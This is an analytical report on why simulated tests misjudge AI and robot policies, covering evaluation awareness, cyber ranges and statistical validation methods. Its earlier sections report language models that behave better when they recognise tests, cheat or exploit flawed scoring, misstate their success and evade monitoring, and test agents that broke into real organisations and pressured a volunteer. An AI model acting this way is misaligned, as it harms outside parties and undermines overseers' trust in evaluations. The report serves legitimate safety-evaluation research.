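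A simple model illustrates the problem. Let p be the share of test runs in which the model recognizes the test, q its rate of misbehavior in those runs, and r its rate when it takes the situation to be real. The test then measures

m = pq + (1 − p)r

Suppose the model recognizes 90 percent of tests. If it never misbehaves in those but misbehaves in 20 percent of situations it believes are real, the test will show a misbehavior rate of 2 percent, a tenth of the rate in real work. If it instead misbehaves in 30 percent of recognized tests, perhaps because it treats them as fiction, and in 2 percent of situations it believes are real, the measured rate will be about 27 percent, far above the rate in real work. The formula assumes that real work never looks like a test to the model, which isn't always true. In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, agents mistook real networks for simulated ones.

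Researchers estimate p in three main ways, and each measures something slightly different:

- They count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. This gives a lower limit, because a model can recognize a test without saying so.
- They show the model a test transcript and a real one and ask which is more realistic. This is probably closer to an upper limit, since a model may spot the difference only when someone asks.
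- They look for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity.

The first method already gives high figures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports stated awareness in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples from alignment tests, which is 67 to 1,489 times the rate of 0.018 percent in real traffic. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn, of the testing organization Apollo Research, describes a rise from 1 or 2 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 percent in an experimental model. Some training meant to make a model safer had at least doubled the rate. Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (June 2026) that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly American levels within months.

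Internal measurements give higher figures for recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal readouts linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for not estimating whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This gives readers something like p in the formula, but not q or r.

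The methods also don't always agree. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models and found a mismatch between what they represented internally, what they wrote, and how they behaved when researchers altered the internal signal. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that checking any of these measures requires data from real deployments. Simulators ordinarily need real data to be checked against, and this data is hardest to get before a model's release.

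### What awareness changes

Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence than counts of how often it says it is being tested. In work Hobbhahn describes, removing this awareness increased covert harmful behavior, and adding it reduced that behavior. So for those models q was lower than r, and safety tests likely made them look safer than they were.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a simple version of the experiment and describes the results as tentative because they came from a couple of days' work. In a staged environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated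 in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), working at OpenAI, compared six models in tests and in similar real situations where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six made the right choice less often in the tests. Stating that the agent was in a test made no significant difference, but stating the test's correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and stating a wrong one lowered it. The models that most often named a wrong objective had the largest gaps between tests and real situations.

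These results conflict less than they seem to. The line in peralice's experiment announced a test and also described the benchmark as a measure of behavior, which is close to stating the objective. An agent that treats a test as a measure of persistence might push past a restriction that it would respect at work, while one that treats it as a measure of honesty might stop cheating. If that's right, the important factor is the purpose the agent attributes to the test. The models also differed, and OpenAI has an interest in finding that its products behave better in use than in tests, so I wouldn't assume that the gap runs in the same direction elsewhere.

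A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort its capability scores. The BrowseComp benchmark measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Doing so is impressive, but a correct answer obtained this way isn't evidence that the model can find such information on the web.

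### More realistic tests

One remedy is to make simulated workplaces harder for agents to recognize as simulations. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another by inventing a scenario and playing everyone and everything in it. They had the first model draft each step several times, had a copy of the second criticize the drafts, and used the most realistic one. They also ran coding agents inside the software used in real deployments, such as Claude Code, so that the instructions and tool descriptions matched those the agents get in real use.

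To measure progress, the researchers asked the tested model to choose the more realistic of two transcripts, one staged and one real. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the staged one half the time. Repeated drafting raised how often the staged one was chosen from 10 to 26 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14 to 23 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2 to 7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1 to 6 percent for GPT-5.5. In coding tests, the two techniques worked better together than either alone.

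The same model picked the drafts and judged the result, so some of the gain may come from picking drafts that the model wrongly favors. But stated awareness, which other models scored, also fell. The larger problem is that even the improved tests lost to real transcripts in roughly three-quarters or more of comparisons.

Another approach builds the simulation from real conversations. OpenAI took about 100,000 public conversations, had five of its models write a new final reply to each, and compared the rates of bad behavior with estimates from its own recent traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also compared how often models showed signs of treating the conversation as a test, and found that simulated deployments were far closer to real traffic than handcrafted alignment tests were. The method works best for common problems, and old conversations can't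 include situations that nobody has yet given an agent.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tries to find out which part of a test makes a model suspect it is being tested. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers summarized real coding tasks that staff had given to Claude Code and ran them in the test environment. Because the tasks are real, any extra suspicion must come from the environment, which the testers can fix. If the task itself makes a model suspicious, it would probably do so in deployment too, so the test is still a reasonable guide to the model's behavior there.

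### Invented dangers and hidden ones

Ahlqvist and colleagues found that greater realism did not consistently raise or lower the amount of bad behavior. In the standard tests, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, when the scenario combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human within reach. The more realistic tests never produced that combination, and the model raised its concerns inside the company instead. The standard tests had made drastic action look common when it was rare, though it may still be possible.

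The standard tests missed a danger in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The harmful request in these tests was usually open, and the model refused. In the realistic versions, the harm came gradually, as part of routine work for a plausible boss, and the model went along with it more often, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. The realistic tests also had longer and subtler scenarios, so the change in behavior may come from the new situations as much as from the model's reduced awareness of being tested.

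Fable 5.2 may be another hidden case. It cheated in about 10 percent of runs across peralice's set of tempting environments, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But when peralice gave it an ordinary benchmark task with flawed scoring, it exploited the flaws. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies and games its scoring about as much as Opus 5.5, and mainly avoids traps it can recognize.

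Records of real work can reveal both errors. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent and evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. A test of ordinary coding work that found either behavior in 50 percent of sessions, or in none, would be hard to reconcile with those figures. Such records help much less with rarer harms. Even if none of 8,600 sessions contained blackmail, the true rate could still be as high as one in 2,900, and coding sessions seldom give an agent an opportunity for blackmail.

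## Cybersecurity tests and networks that turned out to be real

AI agents rarely have reason to attack a computer network in ordinary use, so records of that use can't show how well they would do it. Testers measure this skill in a cyber range, an imitation network that a model tries to break into. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds these ranges from simulated computers, services and weaknesses, arranged so that each successful step opens the way to the next. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and works without human help toward a goal, such as finding protected data.

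### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company, in 6 of 10 attempts. The model completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Both are small networks that nobody defends.

AISI then built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) says GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped its last run, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18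 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The model succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, so with 95 percent confidence its true success rate there is at least 78 percent. But it attacked the same network each time, so more of these runs wouldn't show how it would do on another one.

The lack of a planted route makes Zero Energy more realistic, because weaknesses in real networks are usually accidental. It also makes the result harder to interpret. The models' success is a simulator artifact if they got in through a mistake that only the builders of an imitation network would make, but not if company administrators make the same mistake. Thesis9 also reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

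### Which way the score is wrong

The main reason to think range scores are too high is that the ranges have no active defenders. In July 2026 AISI noted that its ranges also lacked defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had stronger controls but still no security team watching. Suppose defenders have a 5 percent chance of stopping an attacker at each of 32 steps. An attack that never fails on an undefended network would then succeed 0.95^32 of the time, or 19 percent. If the chance were 1 percent per step, it would succeed 72 percent of the time, and a perfect score on the range would not distinguish between the two cases.

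Starting inside the network also raises the score, since a real attacker has to get in first. Cheating that the testers don't catch raises it too. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes tests in which all five models tried shortcuts or actions outside the rules.

Other features make the score too low. AISI limited models to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text they read and write) on its earlier ranges and found that they would probably have done better with more. A real attacker can use better supporting software or deceive employees, but a range usually has no employees to deceive. Once a model solves a range every time, we can't tell from the score how much harder a network it could handle.

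AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the filters that block dangerous requests. That is the right choice for measuring what a model can do, but it overstates what a criminal could do with the public version. Which errors matter also depends on how the score is used. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organizations to reassess their resilience. That advice would still be reasonable if the score were somewhat too high, but the same error would make a forecast of how many companies will suffer break-ins unreliable.

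Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none of the elite ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15, 17 and zero percent. The newer model also did better on the Zero Energy range, but the gap there was much larger, because it always succeeded and the older model never did. Two models are too few to establish that ranges rank models correctly.

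AISI's staff also spent two weeks using frontier models to look for faults in a test copy of the institute's research platform, and AISI reports that they found and fixed several real ones. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a similar trial in British government cyber defense. Both trials suggest that models can find real weaknesses, but neither measures how often a model working alone would get past people trying to stop it.

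### Tests that reached the internet

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on July 30, reports that Claude models had broken into real organizations in six of those runs. Anthropic later found a seventh run, from January. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

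All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside company, had built the environments. A misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told them in its instructions that they had no access. Anthropic also hadn't told them which systems were off limits. It published a longer assessment in September.

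| Model | What it did | How it regarded the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put malicious software in a public repository, where 15 outside systems installed it; used one victim's credentials to enter a security company's database | Maintained that the internet was simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organization's system, then stopped | Took the internet for a replica until it recognized a real company |
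| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and took user data | Recognized the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried eight times in all to abandon an impossible task, but the command didn't work; entered an outside system and read one person's data | Assumed the system belonged to the exercise |

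Meta and Google confirmed similar events in their own tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September 2026.

AISI also had an incident, but its testers had allowed internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs weren't independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

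### Explaining away signs of reality

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe everything was simulated. In September, it conceded it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that the systems were real, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the tool results from the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only 1 percent of its actions. In 72 percent, it treated the evidence as part of the simulation, and in the rest it ignored the question.

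The comparison is a little unfair to the original run, because the copies had a direct question to answer and hadn't read instructions saying there was no internet. The model reasonably trusted those instructions at first, but it never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, even as the signs accumulated over more than 1,800 actions. When outside security scanners installed its software, it took them for actors in the exercise.

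Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When it strengthened the signs that the target was real just before the model committed to its plan, the model said the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. It still went ahead about 45 percent of the time, as before. Only a plain statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by its original route. The model was also twice as likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic described the question as private, 27 percent compared with 13, so its statements may not have been fully candid.

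The internal research model looks better because it stopped by itself, which Anthropic cited in July as grounds for cautious optimism. But when Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognized a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, so the original outcome was probably lucky. Opus 4.7 responded mainly to whether it had permission. Further proof that the company was real barely changed its behavior, but a notice forbidding access cut its rate of engaging with the site from about 69 percent to 23 percent, which was mostly harmless reading.

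Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward whatever let them continue, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals of their own or tried to hide their actions. Anthropic is judging its own products, and METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate.

The company couldn't identify a single cause. It suggests that models may assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. In training, that assumption is nearly always correct and there are no real victims. If this explanation is right, the models carried the habit from simulators into the real world.

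### A danger that the score leaves out

Anthropic's accounts don't mention any of these models finding its flag. An ordinary score would therefore have recorded the runs as failures, the same as runs in which a model gave up and harmed nobody. To tell them apart, a tester has to record what the model did and to whom, as well as whether it finished.

Mistaking a real network for a simulated one is the reverse of evaluation awareness, and it is hard to test for. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake, so the test can't show how often the newer models would make that judgment about a real network.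 An automated auditor also tried to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

The improvement in Anthropic's newer models may not extend to other companies' models. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that solved Zero Energy, attacked software suppliers without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

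A model's biased reasoning can also mislead monitoring software. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, which contained repeated claims that nothing was real. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half.

### Verifying the boundary

The specification for Irregular's range required isolation from the internet, so checking that isolation was a matter of verification. Anthropic acknowledges that neither company knew about the open connection, and that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal it.

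Such a check has to cover the whole cyber range and the full length of a run. The internal research model reached the internet through its target machines, so a test run only from its starting point could have missed the problem. The environment shut down that model's target after 24 hours, while the incident runs lasted up to about 34 hours, and the model began searching elsewhere when the target disappeared. When Anthropic replayed the runs from that moment and offered the model a way to quit without penalty, it always quit within four turns, so a working exit is also worth testing.

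AISI's range had the boundary its designers intended, but they hadn't reconsidered allowing internet access as models improved. Some of its instructions also wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests, which allowed most of the work to resume around the end of September. The controls make the tests less realistic, since a human attacker can use the whole internet.

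### What the break-ins show about skill

The incidents are also unplanned evidence that skills learned in simulation transfer to real networks. Models that had trained and practiced on imitation targets got into real organizations with no further preparation, and the two victims that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't noticed. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions failing to get the flag from its simulated target, then started downloading the real company's data within about 25 actions of finding the company. Anyone judging by the model's performance on the simulated target would have underestimated the danger, at least to that company.

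But these companies were easy to break into. Anthropic says the models used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and no complex vulnerabilities. McKerchar's post for the security company Sophos, *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, argues that such incidents are mainly about containment and that ordinary security practices still determine the outcome. AISI's incident supports this, since a careful person stopped the attack by refusing the code, and ranges seldom include such a person. OpenAI's case is the main counterexample, because its models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape their test.

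The successes are also a selected sample, because Anthropic was searching for break-ins and its published cases don't include every failed attempt on a real system. The six runs disclosed in July are about one in every 23,500 runs it reviewed, but that isn't a success rate, since most of the other runs may never have attacked anything real. The internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and got into one organization.

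That ratio matters little to a criminal who doesn't care who the victim is, because he needs only one weak target among thousands, and the incidents show that models can find one. A well-defended company wants to know its own chance of a break-in, and these cases provide almost no evidence about that. Measuring it would require letting models attack real, defended networks with the owners' permission and counting failures as carefully as successes.

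## What tells a real skill from an artifact across the cases

Like the accidental break-ins, most of the cases support one claim and leave a related one open, so a verdict has to name the claim it applies to. Four verdicts are enough:

- **Skill that transfers.** The policy kept most of its performance in the real system.
- **Skill that depends on unrealistic access or information.** The policy makes good use of something that the real system wouldn't provide.
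- **Artifact.** The performance disappears when someone closes a fidelity gap.
- **Undetermined.** Nobody has run the deciding test, or nobody has published the result.

Unrealistic information is also a fidelity gap, but it should be judged separately because engineers can sometimes supply the missing information. The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge for AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track of Enemies* describes how engineers fitted pods to the X-62A and the crewed F-16 for the 2023 dogfights so that the F-16 could transmit its position and motion. Better sensors might one day provide similar data about an enemy.

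| Case | What the simulator left out | What the AI did that was new | Test outside the simulator | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO's fleet, 1981 | Most of real naval war, including limits on ammunition | Won with 96 mostly slow, cheap ships | Beat human players under the same rules | Transfers to the tournament; undetermined for war |
| Evolved aircraft brakes | Forces too large for the computer to store | Applied a huge force that the simulator recorded as zero | None needed, since the force would destroy the aircraft | Artifact |
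| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Collisions, sensor errors, the flight of shells | Won with precise head-on gun attacks | None of this tactic | Probably depends on unrealistic information |
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | Structural limits, until developers added them | Nothing published | Flights against crewed F-16s, with the score classified | Safe flying transfers; beating pilots undetermined |
| Have Remy, 2025 | Any errors in the missile model | Banked right to turn left | Real aircraft, simulated missile | Flying transfers; evading real missiles undetermined |
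| Swift | Sensor and aerodynamic errors, until developers measured them | Flew tighter turns than champions | Won 15 of 25 real races | Transfers, on that track |
| TCV plasma control | How heat and current spread through the plasma | Replaced several controllers with one network | Controlled real plasma | Transfers; no human to compare |
| ANYmal policies from rebuilt simulators | Falls | Moved recklessly for high imagined returns | Fell in every episode in a separate physics model | Artifact |
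| GIGAFLOW driver | Camera images and real drivers | Learned without examples of human driving | Three other simulators | Undetermined |
| Customer service agents | Vague and impatient customers | Nothing | Success fell from as much as 77.8 percent to 63.6 with people | Most of the skill transfers; the rest of the score is an artifact |
| Zero Energy cyber range | Active defenders | Broke in without a planted route | None planned; other models broke into real companies by accident | Similar skill transfers to weak targets; undetermined for defended ones |

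The most lopsided results in the table, such as the 5–0 dogfights and the perfect score on Zero Energy, had no matching test in the real system. Real contests against the best humans were closer. Swift won 60 percent of its races, and a human won the 2026 drone championship 5–4. The sample is small and uneven, but it is a reason to expect large simulated margins to shrink in real contests.

### Seven checks, cheapest first

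Assessors who have only a simulated score can work toward a verdict in steps. The early checks need little more than the simulator's logs and documentation, and if the result clearly fails them, assessors can avoid paying for a flight test.

| Check | What a pass shows | What a fail shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the moments that decide the result | A few moments produce most of the lead, so assessors can concentrate on them | The lead builds up gradually, through skill or through a small error at every step | Two moments can back each other up, so changing one alone has no effect |
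| 2. List the simulator's assumptions about those moments | They rest on measurements or well-tested physics | At least one is a guess, which may still be right | The list can leave out whatever the simulator omits |
| 3. Compare those moments with the domain of validation | The simulator's record of agreement with reality applies to them | There is no such record for them | Each condition can be within its tested range when the combination isn't |
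| 4. Remove advantages one at a time | The policy can manage without each of them | The policy relies on one, or never practiced without it | Small separate losses can hide a large combined one |
| 5. Vary uncertain parameters | The result doesn't depend on exact values | The strategy works only for some values, which may include the real ones | Every variant can omit the same effect |
| 6. Rerun in an independently built simulator | The result doesn't come from an error unique to the original | The simulators disagree, and either could be wrong | Both can share an error |
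| 7. Record a prediction, then test the real system | The claim holds in the conditions tested | The claim is wrong there, or the test had a fault | The test can be too short or easier than the real task |

Assessors can find the deciding moments fairly easily in a simulator, because they can return to any moment and substitute a different action. Suppose a policy wins 90 percent of its simulated fights, and the assessors let a scripted pilot take over for three seconds at various points. If the win rate drops to 50 percent when the scripted pilot flies the first pass but stays above 87 percent otherwise, the assessors can concentrate on the first pass.

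One easily overlooked assumption behind those moments is that related events are independent. DOT&E's *M&S for Test and Evaluation*, guidance from the Pentagon's operational test office, warns against this. For example, a simulator might give each of three sensors a 10 percent chance of missing an obstacle. If the misses are independent, all three miss it one time in 1,000. But if fog causes nearly all the misses and affects every sensor at once, all three miss it almost one time in ten. A policy that relies on three sensors would look about 100 times safer in the simulator than it is.

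DOT&E also warns against averaging validation results across conditions, because a good average can hide a poor result in the one condition that decides the policy's performance.

Assessors can remove advantages by adding sensor noise, delaying the policy's commands, or hiding information such as an opponent's remaining health. Suppose these changes cut a 90 percent win rate by 10, 12 and 1 points when made separately. If the losses added up, the policy would still win 67 percent of the time with all three changes, but it might win only 35 percent because a delayed command based on a noisy reading is worse than either problem alone. Assessors should also test the changes together. They should then retrain the policy under the harder conditions, since a policy trained without noise may fail even though the task is still possible.

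The human's performance in the simulator also needs checking. GTRI, the Georgia Tech research institute that entered a team in AlphaDogfight, notes that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality. Practice in the simulator would reduce that handicap.

Varying the parameters also helps testers decide what to measure next. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) recommends collecting more live data on the inputs that affect the results most. Wang and colleagues found such an input while training a policy to plan safe shutdowns of TCV's plasma. One real shutdown failed because small errors in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall made the plasma much less stable. The team then added random gap errors to the training, and later shutdowns with similar errors did not lose stability in the same way.

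Passing in a second simulator is stronger evidence of a real skill if that simulator's errors are independent of the first's. Suppose a result is equally likely to be a real skill or an artifact, and a real skill passes in the second simulator 90 percent of the time. If the simulators' errors are unrelated, an artifact passes 10 percent of the time, so a pass raises the probability that the skill is real from 50 to 90 percent. But if there is a 60 percent chance that the second simulator shares the error that produced the artifact, and a shared error always lets the artifact pass, artifacts pass 64 percent of the time and a pass raises the probability to only 58 percent. Simulators from different companies can still share errors if they use the same open-source physics engine or the same estimate of a missile's range.

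Before the real test, the team should write down what it expects and what would count as failure, so that it can't explain away a bad result afterward. In their final experiment, Wang and colleagues raised the plasma current from 140 to 170 kiloamperes, a level at which they had no shutdown data for this kind of plasma. They recorded their predictions first, and both shutdowns succeeded. This was a small step beyond their data, but it tested the model's ability to extrapolate.

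The outcome measure needs checking too. Singh first used the reward from the original training code to score walking policies in the physics test. Two badly damaged simulators ranked third and fourth of nine by that measure, although the policies trained in them only stood still. Singh then added a score for following commands, which exposed the problem.

### How many real trials

If a policy fails with probability p in each independent trial, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

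p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n for large n

Thirty trials without a failure put an upper bound of about 10 percent on the failure rate. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure. For the two successful plasma shutdowns, the upper bound is 78 percent, and Wang and colleagues urge caution about their small samples.

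Exposing a complete artifact can take far fewer trials. Suppose a strategy succeeds in 90 percent of real flights if the simulator is right and 10 percent if it is wrong. Three successes in a row would have a 73 percent chance if the simulator is right and a 0.1 percent chance if it is wrong, so three flights could nearly settle whether the strategy works at all. They would provide very little evidence about rare accidents.

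Small advantages over humans also take many trials to confirm. A drone with a true win rate of 60 percent needs about 150 races to have an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that it is better than its opponent. All these figures assume independent trials under the conditions that matter. Thirty flights from the same starting point in the same weather may provide little more information than one.

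### When simulated and real scores agree

Developers often test several policies in both the simulator and the real system, then report how well the scores agree. If each policy's two scores are plotted as a point, the Pearson correlation measures how close the points are to a straight line, and it equals 1 if they all lie on an upward-sloping line. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same calculation to the policies' ranks, so it equals 1 if the policies rank in the same order in both.

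Neither measure depends on how far apart two misranked policies are in real performance. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore also uses the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this metric finds the largest difference in real score between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all policies. Swapping two policies with real success rates of 70 and 20 percent therefore counts far more than swapping two at 70 and 71 percent.

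A simulator can rank policies correctly and still score them too low or too high. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulator built from a real robot's surroundings ranked three policies correctly on two tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but its success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points too low. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) also reports an accurate ranking of eight policies, but with success rates that were too low. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), the simulated scores were slightly too high. A developer can still use such scores to choose between policies, but not to decide whether a robot is reliable enough to sell.

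A simulator can also rank a few policies correctly by luck, since a random ordering of three policies is right one time in six. *H2RBench* (2026) tests four methods on each of four tasks and pools all 16 pairs of simulated and real scores, because rank statistics from four methods are unstable. But pooling can hide ranking errors. Suppose two methods succeed 80 and 90 percent of the time in reality on an easy task, and 10 and 20 percent on a hard one. A simulator that swaps the two scores on each task ranks the methods wrongly both times, yet the pooled correlation is 0.96 because the simulator correctly identifies the harder task. *H2RBench* also reports rank violations within each task, which would reveal these errors.

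Even when simulated and real scores correlate highly across many policies, the simulated score may not predict how well the strongest policy performs in reality. Weak robot policies often fail for obvious reasons, such as missing the object, that a rough simulator can reproduce. The highest simulated score is also the most likely to be inflated by error.

A simulator might correctly predict the real success rates of 40 ordinary policies, five at each rate from 10 to 80 percent in steps of ten. A 41st policy might exploit a bug and succeed 95 percent of the time in the simulator but 30 percent in reality. The correlation between simulated and real success rates across all 41 would still be 0.91, but a developer who picked the policy with the highest simulated score would get the one that fails 70 percent of the time in reality. The mean maximum rank violation would be about 20 percentage points,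 a much clearer warning. If the developer tested only the 40 ordinary policies on the real robot, both measures would look perfect, so the policy intended for use has to be among those tested.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Real trials can also correct the simulator's average error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to robots. They simulate a policy in many situations, choose some of these at random, and repeat them on the real robot. The estimate of real performance is

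average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the repeated situations

Suppose a robot succeeds in 800 of 1,000 simulated situations, or 80 percent. The team repeats 50 of them on the real robot, with these results:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 32 | 9 |
| Simulated failure | 1 | 8 |

In these 50 situations, the robot succeeds 41 times in simulation and 33 times in reality, so the simulator overestimates the success rate by 16 points. The corrected estimate is 80 − 16 = 64 percent. Its ordinary 95 percent interval is about plus or minus 12 points, compared with 13 for the 50 real trials alone. The 1,000 simulated runs therefore add about as much precision as 13 more real trials would.

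This gain is modest because the correction comes from only 50 pairs. Even a million simulated runs would leave the interval at nearly 12 points. The method helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores, which requires a correlation above 0.5 when both sets of scores are equally spread out.

Badithela and colleagues found similar gains with a real robot arm. They took a policy that had learned to pick up a tomato and tested it on many other objects, using 60 paired trials and up to 700 more simulations. The paired scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method needed over 25 percent fewer real trials to reach the same precision. With a more general policy and four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20 percent.

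When the team left out one difficult starting position, the second policy's correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations no longer helped. Apparently, most of the earlier agreement came from the simulator and the real robot both doing badly at that position. At the easier positions, the simulator couldn't predict which objects would cause trouble. The same simulator can therefore be useful under some conditions but not others.

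The correction applies only to the policy and the range of situations tested, so a retrained policy needs new pairs. It also estimates average performance, not the risk of a rare disaster, which 50 random situations could easily miss.

Researchers are also studying how to choose the real trials. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares methods for choosing camera angles, table heights and object positions within a budget of 100 trials. Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating trials on situations where the simulator is least accurate. That could save effort, but the simple average in their formula would then overrepresent those situations, so the analysis would have to reweight the results.

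### Strategies that experts call absurd

A policy that beats experts by a wide margin probably does something they don't, so its strategy will often look strange whether or not it works in reality. Suppose experts would call 80 percent of real improvements and 95 percent of artifacts absurd. If the two were equally likely beforehand, an expert judgment of "absurd" would raise the probability of an artifact only from 50 to 54 percent.

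Some strange strategies have worked outside the simulator. Swift turned to face the next gate later than human drone pilots do, yet it was faster through the tight turns on a real track. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the humans are used to keeping the gate in view, whereas Swift had learned to fly some maneuvers using its inertial sensor and other visual features. The X-62A's odd left turn also worked in the air.

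Behavior that looks normal isn't good evidence of real skill either, as the inflated scores of the customer service agents show.

The experts' reasons are more useful than their surprise. Assessors learn little from hearing only that nobody flies that way, but if the experts say the aircraft would collide, they have named something the simulator may omit. The developers can then add collisions and retrain the agent. Knowing where the experts' usual practice comes from also helps. A habit that compensates for slow human reactions may be unnecessary for a machine, but a rule based on how aircraft break up still applies to it.

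For the head-on gun attack, a team could test the agent's aim against an uncrewed target, using real sensors and ammunition. It could start with the flight paths far apart and gradually bring them closer, recording a prediction before each flight. If the agent hit the target but then flew into the wreckage, the test would confirm its aim, but the tactic would still be unsafe.

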